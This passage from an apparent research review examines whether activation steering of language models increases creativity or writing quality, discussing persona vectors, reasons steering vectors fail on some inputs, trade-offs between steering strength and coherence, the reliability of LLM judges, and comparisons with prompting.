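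Weight editing also made the proposed uses less useful. Even in the unedited models' answers, usefulness ratings correlated negatively with ratings of originality (−0.49) and surprise (−0.64). Many definitions of creativity require both novelty and usefulness, so the method may have traded usefulness for novelty. A combined measure of originality, surprise and usefulness rose by 15.2%, but this increase could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18).

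### Blending personas

In *BILLY*, Pai, Wang and colleagues (2025) steered text towards creativity using personas such as a creative professional, an environmentalist and a futurist. For each persona, they prompted a model to answer with and without its traits and used an LLM judge to keep only clear examples of each. They took the difference of means as the persona's vector, then averaged the vectors for several personas into one. They compared the result with a prompt asking for creative answers, a prompt asking for several professional perspectives, and a discussion between several models playing different roles.

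GPT-4o-mini scored the answers on a scale up to 5. These are its originality scores, averaged over four sets of questions:

| Model | Creative prompt | Multi-role prompt | Discussion | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.4 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.9 | 4.9 | 3.7 | 5.0 |

Steering beat both prompts by about a point for Qwen and Llama. Gemma scored 4.9 even with the plain creative prompt, which left no room to detect an improvement.

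Pai and colleagues also asked 11 volunteers to score some of the answers. The volunteers gave steering an average of 3.66 for originality, the discussion 3.27 and the creative prompt 2.95. This is encouraging, but there were only 132 scores, or about 11 for each combination of method and question set. The volunteers didn't see any answers from the multi-role prompt, so the claim that steering beats it depends entirely on GPT-4o-mini's scores.

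One of the published examples suggests that GPT-4o-mini may give higher originality scores to ornate language. Asked to redesign a hospital, the model steered with the environmentalist vector proposes community gardens. With the creative professional vector added, it proposes "Fractal Forests" in glass domes that bathe visitors in "iridescent mosaics". Pai and colleagues describe this as a fusion of concepts, but both answers propose a garden, and most of the change is in the vocabulary. Merged vectors that included the creative professional also scored particularly high for originality. If GPT-4o-mini does score ornate language as originality, a vector for ornate language could produce much the same scores.

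### Writing quality, research ideas and rigour

A vector named after quality can represent something much narrower. *Want Better Synthetic Data?* (2026) steers four models in 11 languages with a "Quality" vector, where quality means that a person wrote the text. The aim is to generate training examples for classifiers, and steering made the examples more varied and the classifiers more accurate. Gemma 3 27B's ratings of the examples' fluency, and of whether they matched their label and language, changed only slightly. The vector therefore seems useful for its purpose, but more useful training examples are not necessarily better written.

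*Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-time Stiefel Activation Steering* (2026) steers a model to generate research ideas that differ from one another. An LLM judge, told to be as demanding as reviewers at *Nature* or *Science*, scores the ideas for originality, feasibility and clarity. Using a separate prompt, an LLM also rates how similar four ideas on the same keyword are. Varied ideas aren't necessarily novel, because four very different ideas could all have been published already. A judge that sees only the idea can't search the literature, so its originality score depends on what it learned in training.

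Rigour would be easier to evaluate, at least in mathematics. Researchers could steer a model while it writes proofs in a formal language and count how many a proof checker accepts. If steering made the prose more formal and added caveats but didn't change the number of valid proofs, the vector would represent only the style of rigorous writing. The experiment would also show whether steering damages the reasoning, which a reader might miss in a fluent proof.

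### Why steering fails on some inputs

A steering vector that works on average can still have the wrong effect on many inputs. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how often this happens when steering Llama 2 7B Chat towards 36 behaviours, each with its own set of multiple-choice questions. For each behaviour, they computed a difference-of-means vector from 250 questions and tested whether adding it made the model favour the intended answer more strongly on 500 others. It did on average, but it had the opposite effect on about a third of the questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

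Steering worked better when the activation differences for individual training questions pointed in similar directions. If every difference has length 1 and any two have an average cosine similarity of c, then with many questions, the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and a single difference is √c. This is 0.8 when c is 0.64, so the vector summarises the individual differences well, but only 0.2 when c is 0.04, so the vector is nearly perpendicular to most of them.

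More training data would not solve this problem. Braun and colleagues got almost the same vector from different samples of 200 to 500 examples (cosine similarity above 0.99). So researchers can estimate the average difference precisely even if it describes few individual cases.

Separation between the two groups of activations also predicted success. Braun and colleagues projected the activations onto the steering vector and calculated

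d′ = (m₊ − m₋) / s,

where m₊ and m₋ are the averages for matching and non-matching answers, and s is the typical standard deviation within a group. If both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, a cut-off halfway between the averages classifies 93% of answers correctly when d′ is 3, but only 60% when d′ is 0.5. In the second case, most of the variation along the vector has nothing to do with the behaviour, so moving along it is likely to change other things as well.

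Braun's master's thesis on the same 36 behaviours, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), attributes the failures to using a single straight direction for behaviours that models represent in more complicated ways. This would explain both the scattered differences and the overlapping groups. But poorly written questions could also cause both, and the evidence is a correlation across behaviours in one model.

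Writing quality seems likely to have the same problem, although Braun and colleagues did not test it. One contrast pair might improve an essay's grammar and another the relevance of its argument. Huang, Wang and Hsieh found nearly perpendicular directions for those two criteria, so a vector built from a mix of such pairs would match neither kind of improvement well.

Consistent differences across the pairs help predict whether steering will work, but not whether the researchers have named the vector correctly. Olson and colleagues' pairs may have produced quite consistent differences, because nearly all of them remove events from a story. The resulting vector could then steer very reliably towards eventful stories, whatever the researchers called it.

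### Strength and coherence

The strength of steering also has to suit the input. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 1.4 million steered responses using 150 concepts, 50 prompts and three small open models. GPT-5-nano sorted the responses by whether they lacked the concept, included it in a coherent answer, or no longer answered the prompt coherently. The share that included the concept in a coherent answer rose and then fell as the strength increased.

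Averaged over all strengths, only 11% to 23% of responses succeeded, depending on the model and method. This includes many strengths that were clearly too low or too high, so someone who tunes the strength can expect to do better. But the best strength varied greatly between concepts and somewhat between prompts. A fixed strength, like the one Olson and colleagues chose by hand, will probably be too weak for some stories and too strong for others.

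Fan and colleagues could predict the outcome of steering fairly well from the model's activations over the first few tokens, with a macro-F1 of about 0.7 on new concepts, so a user could stop a failing response early. To train such a predictor for creativity, researchers would first need reliable labels showing which stories steering had made more creative.

Even successful steering can make text less fluent. *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (Zeng, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) steered models towards concepts such as happy or sad and clean or dirty. At the strength where the judge detected the concept in text most often, fluency fell to about three quarters of its normal level. A researcher steering towards happiness can report the loss of fluency separately and let readers weigh it against the gain, but a researcher steering towards writing quality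 has to count it in the result, because fluency is part of quality.

One proposed reason for incoherence is that steering puts a model into states it would never reach by reading text. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) argues that adding a random vector almost always produces activations that no prompt could produce, in both trained and newly initialised models. These activations could still be very close to natural ones. Prompts consist of separate tokens, so the activations they can produce are separate points, and almost any small shift will miss all of them. The result does mean that steering and prompting are not necessarily interchangeable, even when they produce similar text.

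### Who judges steered text

Researchers usually ask an LLM judge whether steering has worked. How well such judges agree with people depends on what they assess. In the table, κ is Cohen's kappa, which has the same scale as the kappa used for essay scores, and r is a correlation:

| Study | What the judge assessed | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Whether a response includes the concept and stays coherent | κ = 0.83 |
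| Zeng and colleagues | Which of two outputs shows more of a concept | κ = 0.62 |
| Pai and colleagues | Originality | r = 0.66 |
| Pai and colleagues | Elaboration, or level of detail | r = 0.40 |

The figures are not directly comparable, but agreement is highest for the question that is easiest to check. Many of Fan and colleagues' concepts are as simple as whether a response contains emojis. GPT-5-nano agreed slightly less with GPT-5.5, a stronger model, than with people (κ = 0.74), so checking it against a second model would not have overstated its reliability here.

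An automatic judge can also agree well with human ratings on average but only weakly in some cases. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) collected more than 7,000 ratings from 190 people for text steered towards different emotions. Human and automatic quality scores correlated at 0.776 on average, but individual correlations ranged from 0.157 to 0.985.

Judges can also favour one method over another, which matters most when researchers are comparing methods. Pai and colleagues' volunteers considered elaboration the main weakness of the discussion between models. They gave the discussion an average of 2.7 for elaboration, compared with 3.4 for the creative prompt. But for Qwen and Llama, GPT-4o-mini scored the discussion about the same as that prompt or higher.

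*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) tested an LLM judge on 100 stories by people and 100 by language models. The human stories came from the same collection of prompts that Olson and colleagues used. People rated the creativity of the two groups about equally, at 3.16 and 3.27 out of 5. The judge gave the human stories an average of 4.90 and every machine-written story a 5. Steered stories are all machine-written, so a judge like this could not detect any improvement in their creativity.

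On the human stories, where the judge's scores varied more, its creativity scores correlated only weakly with people's (Kendall's τ = 0.23, equivalent to an ordinary correlation of about 0.35 if the scores are normally distributed). For surprise, τ was 0.01. Disagreement among the human raters would itself lower these figures. But the judge's creativity scores also seem to measure something different from people's. They were most closely related to its scores for elaboration and unrelated to its scores for surprise, whereas people's creativity ratings were strongly related to their surprise ratings. The judge might therefore give higher creativity scores to stories steered by a vector that only made them more detailed.

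Computed measures did no better. A published "Creativity Index" correlated at 0.07 with people's creativity ratings. Stories whose sentences differed more in meaning tended to get slightly lower ratings, perhaps because readers found them disconnected. This is another reason not to use the distance between words or sentences as a measure of creativity.

Human ratings have problems too. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), people rated 296 steered responses, but 202 of these had only one rater. The raters gave 77% of the responses the top fluency score of 2, and their fluency scores averaged 0.33 points higher than the LLM judge's. The researchers attribute this to leniency, such as ignoring sentences that break off. Because so many responses got the top score, the human scores can't distinguish good text from merely acceptable text.

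In that study, raters were also told to ignore grammar, repetition and awkward phrasing when scoring whether a response followed its instruction. This makes sense when the aim is to add a topic, because raters can score the writing separately. But to judge whether steering improves the writing, they need to compare whole texts without knowing which one came from the steered model.

### Simply asking for it

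A user who wants a more creative story can ask for one. Steering requires access to the model's activations and a search for a suitable strength, so it is only worth using if it works better than a good prompt.

Researchers often compare steering with prompting on *AxBench*, a benchmark that scores how well a model includes a given concept, follows its instruction and stays fluent. The subtitle of *AxBench* (2025) states that even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes this, claiming that sparse autoencoders can outperform those baselines. Neither title shows how steering compares with prompting. According to *MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026), prompting was the best method reported on the benchmark.

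Jafari and colleagues then beat prompting with a method of their own in all six models they tested. Each score goes up to 2, and the combined score is a harmonic mean:

| Model | Method | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Prompting | 1.22 | 1.80 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MetaSteer | 1.68 | 1.82 | 1.27 | 1.55 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Prompting | 1.03 | 1.80 | 1.12 | 1.24 |
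| Gemma 2 9B | MetaSteer | 1.42 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.52 |

The harmonic mean penalises a method that fails on one measure. Scores of 2, 2 and 0.2 have an ordinary average of 1.4 but a harmonic mean of 0.5, so a method can't compensate for broken text by inserting the concept more often.

However, MetaSteer trains small changes to the model's attention weights on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, instead of adding a fixed vector. It uses the same changes for every concept, so the prompt presumably still has to specify which concept to include. The result suggests that training can make a model better at following such prompts, but not that a steering vector can replace them. The benchmark also rewards including a concept, which is much easier to recognise than good writing.

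The evidence that steering increases creativity more than prompting does is mixed. On the word task, steering beat prompting only when the vector came from scored word lists. In Pai and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o-mini was the only judge that compared steering with the multi-role prompt.

A fair comparison would tune prompting and steering equally. Researchers could test as many prompts as steering strengths on one set of story ideas, then generate new stories with the best prompt and, separately, with the best steering strength. Several people would then read a prompted and a steered story on the same idea, without knowing which was which, and choose the more creative one. Adding stories generated with both the prompt and the vector would show whether steering adds anything beyond the prompt.
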